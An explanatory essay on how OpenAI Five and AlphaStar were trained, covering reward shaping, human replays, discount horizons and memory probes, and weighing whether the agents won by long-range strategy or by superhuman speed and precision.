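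OpenAI tried to enlarge the hero pool. In short tests of early training, using 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than using 17, which suggested that the restriction hardly mattered at that stage. But when the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the agent's play with them reached only about the level of the top 5% of players and was not improving fast enough to reach professional standard before the match with OG. OpenAI had not had time to find out why.

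### Monsters with random health

Roshan is a powerful monster that stays in one place on the Dota 2 map. A team that kills it gets an item that brings its holder back from the dead, and OpenAI's list gave every hero 5 points for that. Early agents were far too weak to win the fight, so they learned never to go near Roshan, and they still avoided it when they were strong enough to kill it.

Running more games at once does not solve this problem. If no hero approaches Roshan in any of a hundred thousand simultaneous games, the agent can't learn from them how to beat it. OpenAI instead set Roshan's health in each training game to a random value between zero and full, so in some games even a weak team could kill it in a few blows and collect the reward. An agent that has learned to attack a weak Roshan has a reason to attack a slightly stronger one, and can work up to one at full health. Berner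 and colleagues report no separate test of this change, so how much it added to the agent's skill is uncertain.

Many other things varied from game to game: which heroes were on each team, what they bought, and their starting gold, speed, armour and strength. OpenAI had seen the value of this in 2017, when its first one-against-one agent beat scripted bots but became confused against people. It began to beat people after the team randomised features such as health and speed. Later, one test player kept beating the bot until OpenAI increased the randomisation, and then that player started to lose. (OpenAI's robotics team was using a similar technique at the time.)

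One of these measures turned out to be of little use. Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases, and at one stage the agents tended to keep all five heroes together in one lane. This won fights but gave up the gold in the other two. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to certain lanes and subtracting 0.15 points from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere early in the game. At that rate, 33 seconds in the wrong lane cancelled the reward for a win. But in a later ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, agents without the rule learned about as well in early training.

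OpenAI had a similar experience with creep blocking, where a hero slows its own side's computer-controlled soldiers by standing in their way. The one-against-one bot had learned this from a special reward. Then a team member left a two-against-two model training over a holiday and returned to find that it had learned to creep block without one. Some of the designers' guidance was therefore unnecessary, but they could not tell in advance which parts.

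### AlphaStar's human games

AlphaStar began by imitating people. DeepMind trained a network to predict a human player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before learning anything from playing, the resulting agent rated above 84% of human players on the official server.

DeepMind kept using the recordings after AlphaStar started playing against other agents. It summarized the player's strategy in each recording as z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. In many training games, a main agent received a z from a randomly chosen human game and extra reward for following it. DeepMind measured how closely the agent had followed the opening by counting the changes needed to turn the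 agent's list of buildings and units into the human's. In the rated games against people, AlphaStar received no z and chose its own strategy.

DeepMind also penalised the agent for departing from human play. The penalty grew as the probabilities the agent gave to possible actions moved further from those the imitating agent would have given. If people sometimes built aircraft in a certain position, an agent that had almost entirely stopped doing so received a penalty, even if it was winning.

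Vinyals and colleagues used a reduced set-up, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss games, and much shorter training, to test how much all this helped. They calculated ratings from game results, with a bot that never acts rated 0.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
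| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was much worse than the weakest built-in bot. DeepMind puts even the "elite" bot only around the level of Gold, the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues. The agent still had a lot of practice. The reinforcement-learning runs lasted up to 10 billion steps, which is something like 60 to 120 years of play at AlphaStar's usual pace. That is only about a twentieth of what each agent in the final league received, so more training might have helped, but the gap between 149 and 1,540 is large.

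The middle of the table is more surprising. After imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points when nothing kept the agent close to human play, but 604 with the penalty and z. It seems that human games gave AlphaStar more than a good starting point, and that much of what it gained from its own play depended on continued pressure to try what people do. It still improved far beyond imitation, from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%.

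If the 971,000 human games averaged ten minutes each, they add up to about 18 years of play, compared with a thousand years or more for each agent in the final league. The human share of the experience was tiny, so years of play are a poor guide to where the skill came from.

### What extra copies could not supply

Vinyals and colleagues use the example of aircraft to explain why AlphaStar needed human games. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units must do several things to switch to aircraft. It has to put up the right buildings, build the aircraft and then control them skilfully, over thousands of steps. If it does any of this badly, it will lose more often than with its usual army, and training will make it less likely to try again. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. DeepMind wrote that even with a strong league there would be "almost no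 chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

An invented example shows why running more copies is of limited help. Suppose building a working air force requires ten particular decisions, and the agent makes each of them in 5% of games. If the decisions are independent, the agent makes all ten in 0.05^10 of games, or about one in ten trillion. AlphaStar's league played very roughly a billion games. Twenty times as many machines would have raised that to twenty billion, which only offsets the 1-in-20 chance of one of the ten decisions. Real decisions are not independent, and an agent may get some benefit from a half-finished plan. But when half-finished plans lose games, as they do here, training makes the agent less likely to take those decisions.

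Parallel copies therefore multiply the experience that an agent can already reach. People provided much of the help it needed to reach other experience, by weakening Roshan or showing the agent nearly a million games in which somebody had already worked out how to use aircraft. Weakening Roshan required a simulator that the designers could alter. Imitation, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, works only where many human demonstrations exist, and they also needed knowledge of StarCraft II to decide what to put in z. Even with millions of human replays, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which deals with learning the game from recordings alone, describes good coverage of the possible situations and actions as almost impossible.

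Some strategy games need much less of this help. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by plain self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing and no human games. After seven days on four GPUs, it was better than any human player. It beat the two strongest by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months of public play. Generals.io also hides information and requires long-range planning, so neither feature by itself makes human guidance necessary. But it is a simpler game than StarCraft II. All armies are of the same kind, and players do not have to work through a series of buildings before a new strategy starts to work. AlphaStar may therefore still have needed human games.

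OpenAI Five also benefited from ten months of trial and error by its engineers. After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch, using its final code and settings. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing power that the original had used for learning, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one. Part of the improvement may have come from the clean start, since the original had been through more than twenty major design changes. The new run also needed some human help. An item called the Divine Rapier was making the agent worse, and the agent's skill continued to rise when the team banned the item. Berner and colleagues say that they could not have trained the second agent without the lessons of the first. The engineers had learned those lessons in sequence, using the result of each change to decide on the next, with a major revision about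 every two weeks.

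## What did the agents learn about long-range strategy?

When a Dota 2 team gathers to attack a tower, it gives up gold its heroes could have collected in the meantime. Good players routinely make such sacrifices, but an agent will learn to make them only if its training gives enough weight to later rewards. The designers control that weight with the discount factor γ, the number just below 1 in the formula for surprises.

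### How far ahead rewards counted

A reward that arrives n timesteps from now counts γ^n times as much as the same reward would count now. To see how far ahead this reaches, imagine an agent that earns 1 point at every timestep forever. With discounting, its total is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.998 the total is 500, so discounting has roughly the same effect as counting the next 500 timesteps in full and ignoring the rest. If each timestep covers T seconds of the game, the horizon is

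H = T / (1 − γ).

Each OpenAI Five timestep lasts 0.1333 seconds. The horizon is 0.1333 / 0.002 = 67 seconds with γ = 0.998, and 0.1333 / 0.0003 = 444 seconds, or 7.4 minutes, with γ = 0.9997.

In June 2018 OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, and described the change as lengthening the half-life of rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. A half-life is the delay after which a reward counts half as much, while a reward one full horizon away counts about 37% as much. The half-life is therefore about 69% of the horizon, so these figures agree with horizons of 67 and 444 seconds. Both half-lives were long for the time. The longest in the paper that introduced PPO, OpenAI Five's learning algorithm, was half a second.

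OpenAI later raised the horizon to 14 minutes. The table shows how much a reward counts after different delays.

| γ | Horizon | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 41% | 0.01% | practically nothing |
| 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 72% | 4% | practically nothing |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 87% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 93% | 49% | 6% |

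Suppose a hero can either pick up 200 gold now or help destroy an outer tower, which will fall in 90 seconds. OpenAI's reward list gives 1.2 points for the gold and 2.25 for the tower. With a horizon of 67 seconds, the tower is worth only 0.58 points now, so training favours the gold, but with a horizon of 7.4 minutes it is worth 1.84, so training favours the tower. (This leaves out the sharing of rewards within the team.) OpenAI noticed that its agent put towers and control of the map ahead of gold, as many professionals do, and took this as a sign that the agent was optimising over a long horizon.

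Even 14 minutes is short compared with a whole game of Dota 2. At the start of a 45-minute game, the 5 points for winning count for about 0.2, the same as 34 gold. OpenAI Five therefore learned its opening mostly from the shaped reward. Early gold and towers help a team win half an hour later, but the designers already knew that and rewarded both directly. Some of what looks like long-range strategy in OpenAI Five may be human foresight built into the immediate rewards.

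AlphaStar is a better test in this respect. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount the result of the game, because they wanted the reward to reflect the true goal of winning. An eventual win counted as much for a decision in the first second as for one in the last, so the horizon was the whole game. But a game lasted only about ten minutes, which is shorter than OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon. At an average of 0.37 seconds per step, that is about 1,600 steps, compared with 20,000 in a game of Dota 2. Extra rewards for following human strategies also helped AlphaStar.

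### Testing a longer horizon

Berner and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon would make a skilled agent better. They took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training in several runs, each with a different horizon, including one that stayed at three minutes for comparison. They then measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. They reported that agents with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though each further increase helped less.

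"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" found that longer reward horizons improved play, and concluded that training could correctly credit actions for rewards 6 to 12 minutes later. The experiment supports this fairly well, since all the runs began with the same network. However, a longer horizon also gives distant rewards more weight relative to immediate ones. Five minutes before the end of a game, a win counts for about 0.9 points with a three-minute horizon and 3.3 with a twelve-minute one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better decisions near the end, when winning began to outweigh collecting gold.

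The agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the OG match also shows how much a long horizon matters. It began with a three-minute horizon and switched to six minutes after about 20 days. By then its TrueSkill was 232, compared with 254 for the agent that beat OG. The three-minute horizon had been enough for most of the climb from random play, though a gap of 22 points is still large. The new agent overtook the old one without reaching the planned 14-minute horizon, so Berner and colleagues concluded that the increase from 6 to 14 minutes had not been important.

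After OpenAI Five's defeats in Vancouver in 2018, Susan Zhang, an engineer on the project, blamed them partly on its limited horizon. TechRadar quotes her as saying that the agents "simply don't have any mechanism to 'plan' for more than 14 minutes". That figure matches the horizon, but rewards beyond it still count. A reward 28 minutes away has 14% of the weight of an immediate one, and the shaped reward can serve as a proxy for even later results.

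A horizon determines which consequences can influence training, but an agent can have a long horizon without having a plan. It may learn to collect gold early because this has tended to help ten minutes later, without forming any intention about what to do then. To find out whether OpenAI Five had anything like a plan, researchers had to look inside the network.

### What the agent's memory contained

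OpenAI had expected to need advances such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent can choose large actions, such as "attack that tower", that each cover many small ones. OpenAI Five worked without it, choosing only small actions several times a second, but its heroes would still cross the map together and attack the same building.

Any long-range plans would most likely be in the network's memory, a set of numbers that it carries from each timestep to the next. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict future events from these numbers alone. The decoders predicted such things as where a hero would go, which enemy buildings it would help destroy, and whether it would soon kill an enemy or die.

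For each event, a decoder learned to output a number that was higher the sooner the event would happen. The target for an event n timesteps away was γ^n, this time with γ = 1 − 1/900, which gives a horizon of two minutes. The decoder should output 0.78 for a tower that will fall in 30 seconds and 0.47 for one that will fall in 90 seconds. If the event is far off or never happens, the number should be close to zero.

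Training these decoders did not change how the agent played. They could use only information already in the agent's memory, which was there because it had helped the agent earn reward or was a by-product of learning to do so. The decoder that predicted victory was a slight exception, because training it had a very small influence on the rest of the network.

Raiman and colleagues used 1,000 games of self-play to compare the memories of agents from different stages of training. Predictions of the team's own attacks improved until about version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving through version 56,000, the last one tested. The decoders also recognised attacks earlier when they used the memory of a more experienced agent. Raiman and colleagues concluded from these tests and the games against OG that the agent planned attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

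In the first OG game, for example, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to attack them, and the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside OG's base, which came 29 seconds after that. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map, and later one on a tower in OG's base. When an OG hero came to defend the base, the decoders stopped predicting a further attack.

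Berner and colleagues describe two other attacks in the first game that went less smoothly. In the first, two of OpenAI Five's heroes began attacking a tower at the bottom of the map, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose. Then OG's heroes chased them off, and the predicted chance fell back to zero. Soldiers on OpenAI Five's side, which the game controls, destroyed the tower half a minute later. In the other attack, which came later, all five heroes went after a tower in the middle. Just before it fell, a few OG heroes came to save it. Most of OpenAI Five's heroes left to chase them, and the predicted chance that those heroes would help destroy the tower dropped too.

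### Predicting who would win

The network used the same memory to estimate its chance of winning. In the first game against OG, which OpenAI Five won, the estimate fell about five minutes in, when OpenAI Five lost three heroes in quick succession. At around 18 minutes, it killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its whole team in the middle of the map, and advanced with an estimated 95% chance of winning.

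The estimate could also strongly favor one side before play began, when almost the only information was which heroes each side had. In an exhibition in August 2018, the network gave OpenAI Five a 95% chance of winning the first game and 76.2% the second, and OpenAI Five won both. Human observers had thought the first match-up was about even. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave OpenAI Five bad heroes. OpenAI reports that the estimate started at 2.9% and rose to 17% at one point, but the program lost. The starting estimate favored the eventual winner in all three games, though three games are too few to show that the percentages were accurate.

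According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG began the match with an unorthodox line-up of heroes meant to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and random events. But after OG chose its first hero, the network's estimate of its own chances of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. It rated OG's last two choices as the best available, including Riki, a hero that people and OpenAI Five play very differently. All of OG's heroes came from the 17 that OpenAI Five had practised with in random combinations, though the line-up may have been unusual for professionals.

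### Prediction and planning

An agent that predicts victory accurately does not necessarily have a plan for winning. Berner and colleagues point out that even fairly inexperienced spectators can tell who is ahead. AlphaStar did not use its value function during matches, because only training required it.

The predicted attacks are better evidence, since they concern what the agent itself will do. But the memory might contain little more than the direction in which the heroes are moving. If four heroes are walking towards a tower with nobody in the way, a decoder could predict an attack without any information about a plan. The decoders also predicted attacks by the other team. OpenAI Five's memory cannot have contained the enemy's actual plan, so those predictions must have been based on what was happening in the game. Predictions of its own attacks could have worked the same way.

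The sudden changes fit both explanations too. When OG's heroes arrived at the tower, the agent may have dropped a plan, or the situation may have changed to one where attacks rarely succeed. Researchers could try to distinguish these by giving a similar decoder only the visible state of the game and seeing whether it did worse. A more direct test would be to alter the memory mid-attack. If the heroes then turned towards a different tower, that would show that the memory affects where they go. Raiman and colleagues reported neither test.

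OpenAI Five's memory contained useful information about the team's next objective up to a minute and a half ahead, and this information reached further ahead as training went on. This is impressive for a network that received no instruction to plan and whose training traced the effects of memory back only 2.1 seconds at a time. But a minute and a half is much shorter than the 6 to 12 minutes in the horizon experiment. OpenAI Five seems to have learned from consequences many minutes away while making plans, if they were plans, that reached about a minute ahead.

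### How the playing style changed

The way the agents played also changed during training, and largely towards strategies that take longer to pay off.

Early versions of OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources. The agents won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but if the enemy avoided fighting, the agents fell behind with no way to recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later versions gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still fought in groups when well ahead, but avoided fights and built up resources when behind.

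OpenAI Five also arrived at a strategy that had become popular among professionals only in the previous few years. It repeatedly gave up the area where its heroes could collect gold most safely in order to control the enemy's equivalent area. The professional commentator Blitz told OpenAI that he had learned this only after eight years of play, when a professional team explained it to him.

The final agent still moved its heroes around the map much more than human players did, and it was quicker to use items and powerful abilities that take a long time to recharge. People tend to save these for a better opportunity. The agent may have placed too little value on the future, or people may be too cautious.

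These descriptions come mostly from comments by human players, and Berner and colleagues warn that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and probably reflects the shaped reward. The rules of the training games also influenced the style. Until August 2018, each hero had its own courier that enemies could not kill, a rule that ordinary Dota 2 does not have. The couriers brought a steady supply of healing items, so the heroes could attack almost without pause when they would normally have had to retreat and recover. OpenAI believed that this rule had produced the agent's high-pressure style.

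AlphaStar's strategies developed in a similar direction. Early in the league that DeepMind announced in January 2019, agents favoured risky rushes, which try to win quickly with a surprise attack. Later agents abandoned these for economic strategies, such as building more workers than usual or sacrificing two expensive flying units to disrupt the enemy's workers. DeepMind compared this to how players had discovered new strategies over the years. After his defeat, TLO said the agent had used strategies he had not thought of.

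New strategies are not necessarily better against people. Professionals discussed copying AlphaStar's extra workers but apparently did not adopt the idea over the next two years, so it may have suited AlphaStar's league better than human tournaments. For the final version, DeepMind trained 17 separate opponents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents improved against these opponents during training, which suggests that the agents were learning more than how to beat one another.

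### Was there strategic reasoning?

After DeepMind published the final results, critics argued that AlphaStar was excellent at controlling units and running an economy but hardly used strategy. They said it had a few reliable openings for each race, carried them out very well, and adapted little to what the opponent was doing. They saw no sign that it chose its actions, as a strategic player does, by predicting how the opponent would respond.

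One interpretation is that AlphaStar's league took the place of strategic reasoning by the agents. Suppose a rush wins 60% of games against the current opponents, so training makes it more common. Agents that defend against it then win more often, so they become more common too. Once the rush wins only 40% of games, it starts to disappear. The league ends up with agents that behave as though someone had thought through the attack and the defence, though no agent had to do so. But this process can only prepare an agent for attacks that have appeared in the league.

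The opposing argument is that reasoning about causes is a kind of computation, and training can in principle produce any computation a network is large enough to carry out. The network inside AlphaGo Zero, one of DeepMind's Go programs, supports this. Even without searching through future moves, it plays at about the level of a professional, including in positions that were not in its training. Memorisation alone can't easily explain that. If a network can evaluate a new Go position, it might also be able to predict what an enemy army will do.

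AlphaGo Zero is an imperfect comparison because it used search during training. Its network learned to choose the moves that a search had found to be best, so it may have absorbed the results of explicit reasoning. AlphaStar had no search to learn from. It learned from nearly a million human games, and many of the players had presumably thought about what their opponents would do, but the data contained only their actions, not their reasons.

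Some evidence from OpenAI Five also counts against pure memorisation. The network represents each item and action as a list of numbers, and Raiman and colleagues found that items and actions with similar functions came to have more similar lists during training. An agent with such representations can apply what it has learned about one item to a similar one. This helps it cope with new situations, but it falls well short of working out a strategy.

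AlphaStar's games offer evidence both for and against the view that it learned long-range strategy. In one game as Terran, it placed its factories so that they trapped its own units. Terran players can lift these buildings into the air, which would have freed the units, but AlphaStar destroyed one and immediately began to rebuild it in the same place, before the units had moved. In another game, it had learned to build a barrier at the entrance to its base and raise it during an attack, but the barrier had a gap, and AlphaStar raised it after the enemy had already run through.

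Both mistakes suggest that AlphaStar had learned which actions usually go with winning but not what those actions are for. They are weaker evidence for the critics' case than they appear, though. The trapped units come from a version DeepMind tested partway through training. The position of a single building also rarely decides a game, so training provides very little information about it, and an agent could reason well about armies and still place buildings badly.

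AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1 in exhibition games soon after DeepMind published its final results. In the game it lost, AlphaStar had built units that were good against an early attack. Serral survived into the late game and began to destroy them with stronger units, but AlphaStar kept building the same ones until the game ended. Critics attributed this to its training, since AlphaStar's own Zerg agents relied on early attacks and its Terran agent had therefore seldom practised against a strong late-game army. That explanation seems incomplete, because a person who had never faced such an army could still have noticed that the current units were losing and tried something else.

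AlphaStar did react to opponents in simpler ways. It sometimes sent a unit early in the game to check for a particular enemy building, and it moved its army to meet attacks it saw coming. OpenAI Five's change of course at the towers was a similar reaction. The critics were wrong if they meant that the agents ignored their opponents. They had a stronger case that the agents rarely changed their whole strategy in response to what they saw. A trained network could in principle make such changes, but the games contain little evidence that either of these networks did.

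### Strategies from training and strategies from thinking

The disagreement is partly about where a strategy comes from. Training can produce one gradually over many generations of agents, or a player can devise one during a game after seeing something unexpected. Someone watching a single match may be unable to tell which happened, because a response that took thousands of years of play to develop can look like a clever idea the player just had.

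During a match, the weights of OpenAI Five's and AlphaStar's networks stay fixed and only their memory changes. This alone doesn't rule out new strategies, since a pocket calculator's circuits are fixed too, and it can still work out a sum that nobody has entered before. The question is whether training gave the networks a general method for working out strategies or a large collection of good responses.

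Brockman leaned towards the second description. In a post the day after OpenAI Five beat OG, he compared it to an insect (reproduced in Packt Hub, 2019). He wrote that it had trained on an evolutionary timescale and acted on "instincts", which could handle even unexpected events, but that it "can't quickly adapt to pick up new skills". This agrees with most of what is known about how the agents played. It also helps explain why OpenAI Five could recover from a bad start, which it had practised in a huge number of games, but could not invent a new approach between one game and the next.

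The contrast with people is easy to exaggerate, because most human strategy, in games and elsewhere, comes from other people's experience. Over many years and thousands of matches, professional players had developed the strategy of giving up their own safe area, and Blitz learned it from one of their teams. But he needed only one conversation, while OpenAI Five had to play enough games for the strategy to start winning.

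## Did they win by strategy or by speed and precision?

A StarCraft II player can pull each damaged unit out of a fight just before it dies and send it back once the enemy has picked another target. If the armies are equal, a player who does this will probably win the battle, and perhaps the game, without a better plan. A person can do this with a few units at a time, but a program that sends commands straight to the game can do it with dozens.

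Agents also have to learn fast, precise control of their units, but the results of that control arrive within seconds. If centuries of play had mainly taught AlphaStar and OpenAI Five to handle their units well, the two systems would be weak evidence on whether compressed experience can teach decisions whose benefits come much later.

### AlphaStar in January 2019

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa received a list of every visible unit anywhere on the map, with its properties, and gave orders by naming units and coordinates, without a screen, mouse or keyboard. A human player sees about one screenful at a time and has to keep moving the camera.

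DeepMind argued that none of this had decided the matches, and that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, both in its overall strategy and in its handling of units. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. A new version that had to move a camera became almost as strong as the original on DeepMind's internal leaderboard.

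An average action rate can hide short bursts of much faster play. A player who averages 280 actions per minute could act at a rate of 216 for 50 seconds of each minute and at 600 for the other ten, during a battle. DeepMind's cap on the agents' actions allowed 50 in any five seconds, or 600 per minute. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind explained in an added note that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

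Aleksi Pietikäinen, who wrote a widely read critique of the matches, put the bursts much higher. According to the summary in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he found rates above 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and said that the fastest people cannot keep up 500 for more than a second or two. Boing Boing reports his explanation that AlphaStar had picked up people's habit of making useless extra clicks from the recorded games, and that DeepMind had to set a loose cap to leave room for them. But one reply on LessWrong pointed out that useless clicks don't win battles, so to the extent that AlphaStar was wasting actions, its high rate exaggerates its advantage.

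The most careful attempt to answer this question came from AI Impacts, an organisation that studies AI progress. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) compared the five MaNa games with 15 tournament games played by professionals whom StarCraft fans considered exceptionally fast. He recorded the highest five-second action rates in each game, then watched the replays to see whether the player was fighting at the time.

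| Five-second bursts | Actions per minute |
|---|---|
| Professionals, outside combat | often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals, in combat | mostly 200 to 350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest combat peak of AlphaStar in a win over MaNa | just under 500 |

The second MaNa game shows why comparing peak action rates requires knowing what the actions were. MaNa's peak of 615 actions per minute was higher than AlphaStar's 495, but he reached it early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. The champion Serral once kept up 600 actions per minute for ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key to produce more units.

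Korzekwa found 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions per minute in combat for five seconds, and six when it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. He was not confident that any of the professionals had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat once he left out useless clicks and orders to buildings. His figures are well below Pietikäinen's, perhaps because StarCraft II's own counter can count one command several times. He concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed.

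He also thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. He was not an expert player, he judged by eye which actions belonged to a fight, and his software sometimes got the timing of events wrong by a few seconds. Still, errors of that size are unlikely to explain a gap between 215 and almost 500, and choosing unusually fast professionals should have made the gap smaller.

MaNa thought AlphaStar won because of how it controlled its units, since the games had contained few crucial decisions. In one game, AlphaStar attacked with Stalkers, units that can teleport short distances, although MaNa had built Immortals, which normally beat them. AlphaStar surrounded his army with several groups of Stalkers and controlled them all at once. This control made Stalkers the right choice for AlphaStar when they would have been the wrong one for a person, so its strategy can't simply be separated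 from its speed.

Defenders of the result had two good arguments. The first was that speed had never been enough before. Vinyals and colleagues note that earlier StarCraft programs could carry out tens of thousands of actions per minute or see the entire map, yet none had beaten even a strong amateur. AlphaStar must therefore have been much better than those programs at running an economy and deciding what to build and when to fight.

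The other argument, from a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, is that people can click fast enough to control units one by one but can't work out quickly enough where to click. On this view, AlphaStar won by thinking faster, as a computer does in speed chess. That may well be true, but most of this thinking was about what a unit should do in the next second, so thinking faster is poor evidence of long-range strategy. Another commenter suggested playing StarCraft at a tenth of its normal speed as a better test.

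DeepMind's camera experiment is not enough to support its claim either. The leaderboard measured strength against other agents, and a camera does not limit how fast an agent can issue commands within one screen. MaNa also won his only game against a camera version, although that version had trained for just seven days. In the January matches, AlphaStar combined sound strategy with control that no person could match, and the control was probably why it won its games against MaNa.

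### AlphaStar in October 2019

DeepMind changed the conditions for the final version after consulting professional players and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft II. The agent now had to move a camera, and it received little more than the position and owner of enemy units outside the camera's view. It could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute, and camera moves counted toward this limit. DeepMind says one action can include selecting units, choosing an order and picking a target, so the game may count it as up to three.

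The agent took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. If something happened halfway through an average gap, the agent would respond after about 185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds. It could take much longer, because the agent sometimes chose to wait several seconds.

In its rated online games, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on its race, while its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317. Its peaks were also lower, though comparing peaks has the same weakness here as it did with MaNa, because human peaks contain many useless clicks. But Korzekwa looked at replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar online and found that its fastest burst was 380 actions per minute, outside combat.

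AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It never pressed the wrong key, and it could select any group of its units, including units off the screen, more flexibly than people can. It also received some facts that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon a visible enemy unit could fire again. Vinyals and colleagues say the agent did not seem to exploit its extra abilities in selecting and targeting, because it had learned from human games.

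TLO found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He was not a neutral judge, because he had co-written the paper and helped to set the limits.

The imitation-only agent ranked in the top 16% of players and the final agent in the top 0.2%, which is a stronger reason to credit the training. Perfect key presses cannot explain the improvement, because both agents had them and played online with the same kind of interface. The final agent must have learned something from training on its own games, though that could include better control of units as well as better strategy.

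The new conditions also seem to have weakened AlphaStar somewhat. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method by applying it to TLO's 200 most recent games, which gave him a rating of 6,334. AlphaStar's three agents were rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. By their formula, TLO would have been the favourite against all three, with the Protoss agent winning about 46% of games and the Zerg agent about 19%. Yet the January version had beaten him 5–0. This fits the view that the earlier wins depended heavily on the interface, but other things had also changed. TLO had not played his usual race in the 5–0 match, and the final version had to cope with all three races and four maps, while the earlier one had played a single race on a single map.

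### What happened when DeepMind changed the action limit

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the limit by training agents with allowances from zero to unlimited, in the same reduced set-up they used to measure the value of human games. An agent with the standard allowance reached a rating of 1,540. Agents with less did worse, as expected, but so did agents with twice the allowance or no limit.

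The AlphaStar paper suggests that an agent allowed more actions may work more on controlling its units and less on learning varied strategies. This is plausible, because better control wins some games almost immediately, whereas a new strategy, such as switching to aircraft, may lose for a long time before it works. If this is right, limiting an agent's speed not only makes the contest fair but also changes what the agent learns from the same amount of play.

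Vinyals and colleagues did not report whether the faster agents used fewer strategies. Another possible explanation is that agents that acted more often completed fewer games, because every run had the same maximum number of steps. The faster agents might also have caught up with longer training.

The slowest agents may be better evidence about strategy. An agent with a tenth of the standard allowance, or about two actions every five seconds, still rated at least 1,145, compared with 936 for the agent that only imitated people. Reinforcement learning therefore taught AlphaStar a good deal that was useful even at very low speed, such as what to build and when to attack. This is probably the best evidence that the final version owed much of its skill to its decisions, although the test covered only one map and one match-up, and most of the opponents were other versions of AlphaStar.

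### OpenAI Five

A Dota 2 player usually controls one hero, so the number of actions matters less than in StarCraft II, where a player may have an army of a hundred units. OpenAI reported that its June 2018 agents took 150 to 170 actions per minute and could not exceed 450, since they acted only on every fourth frame. Reaction time matters more, and the June version reacted in 80 milliseconds, much faster than a person. In July OpenAI slowed this to 200 milliseconds and reported at the time that it saw no sign that the agents played differently. It attributed their strength to teamwork rather than reflexes.

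The final version of OpenAI Five took 217 milliseconds on average to react. An event could happen at any point in a group of four frames, and the game ran for another four frames while the network computed its response, so the delay ranged from five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests.

The real advantage was probably larger than 33 milliseconds. In a simple laboratory test, a person only has to press a button when a signal appears, but in a Dota 2 fight a player has to notice which of ten heroes has acted, recognise the action and choose a response. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that 250 milliseconds is likely to be too low for human reaction time in a real game. OpenAI Five's reaction time also stayed the same however crowded the fight became.

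The agent also had better access to information. Every 0.133 seconds, each hero's network received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, including the exact health of each unit and the items that visible heroes carried. Human players have to click on a hero or open a menu to find some of this out. Berner and colleagues do not think this difference distorted the comparison much, but they report that OpenAI Five was unusually good at judging when a badly wounded hero could risk an attack. Exact health figures must have helped with that.

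Earlier versions may have had a more serious advantage. OpenAI removed some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, according to its record of changes. That was after the program beat a team of commentators and former professionals, but before its defeats in Vancouver and all its 2019 wins.

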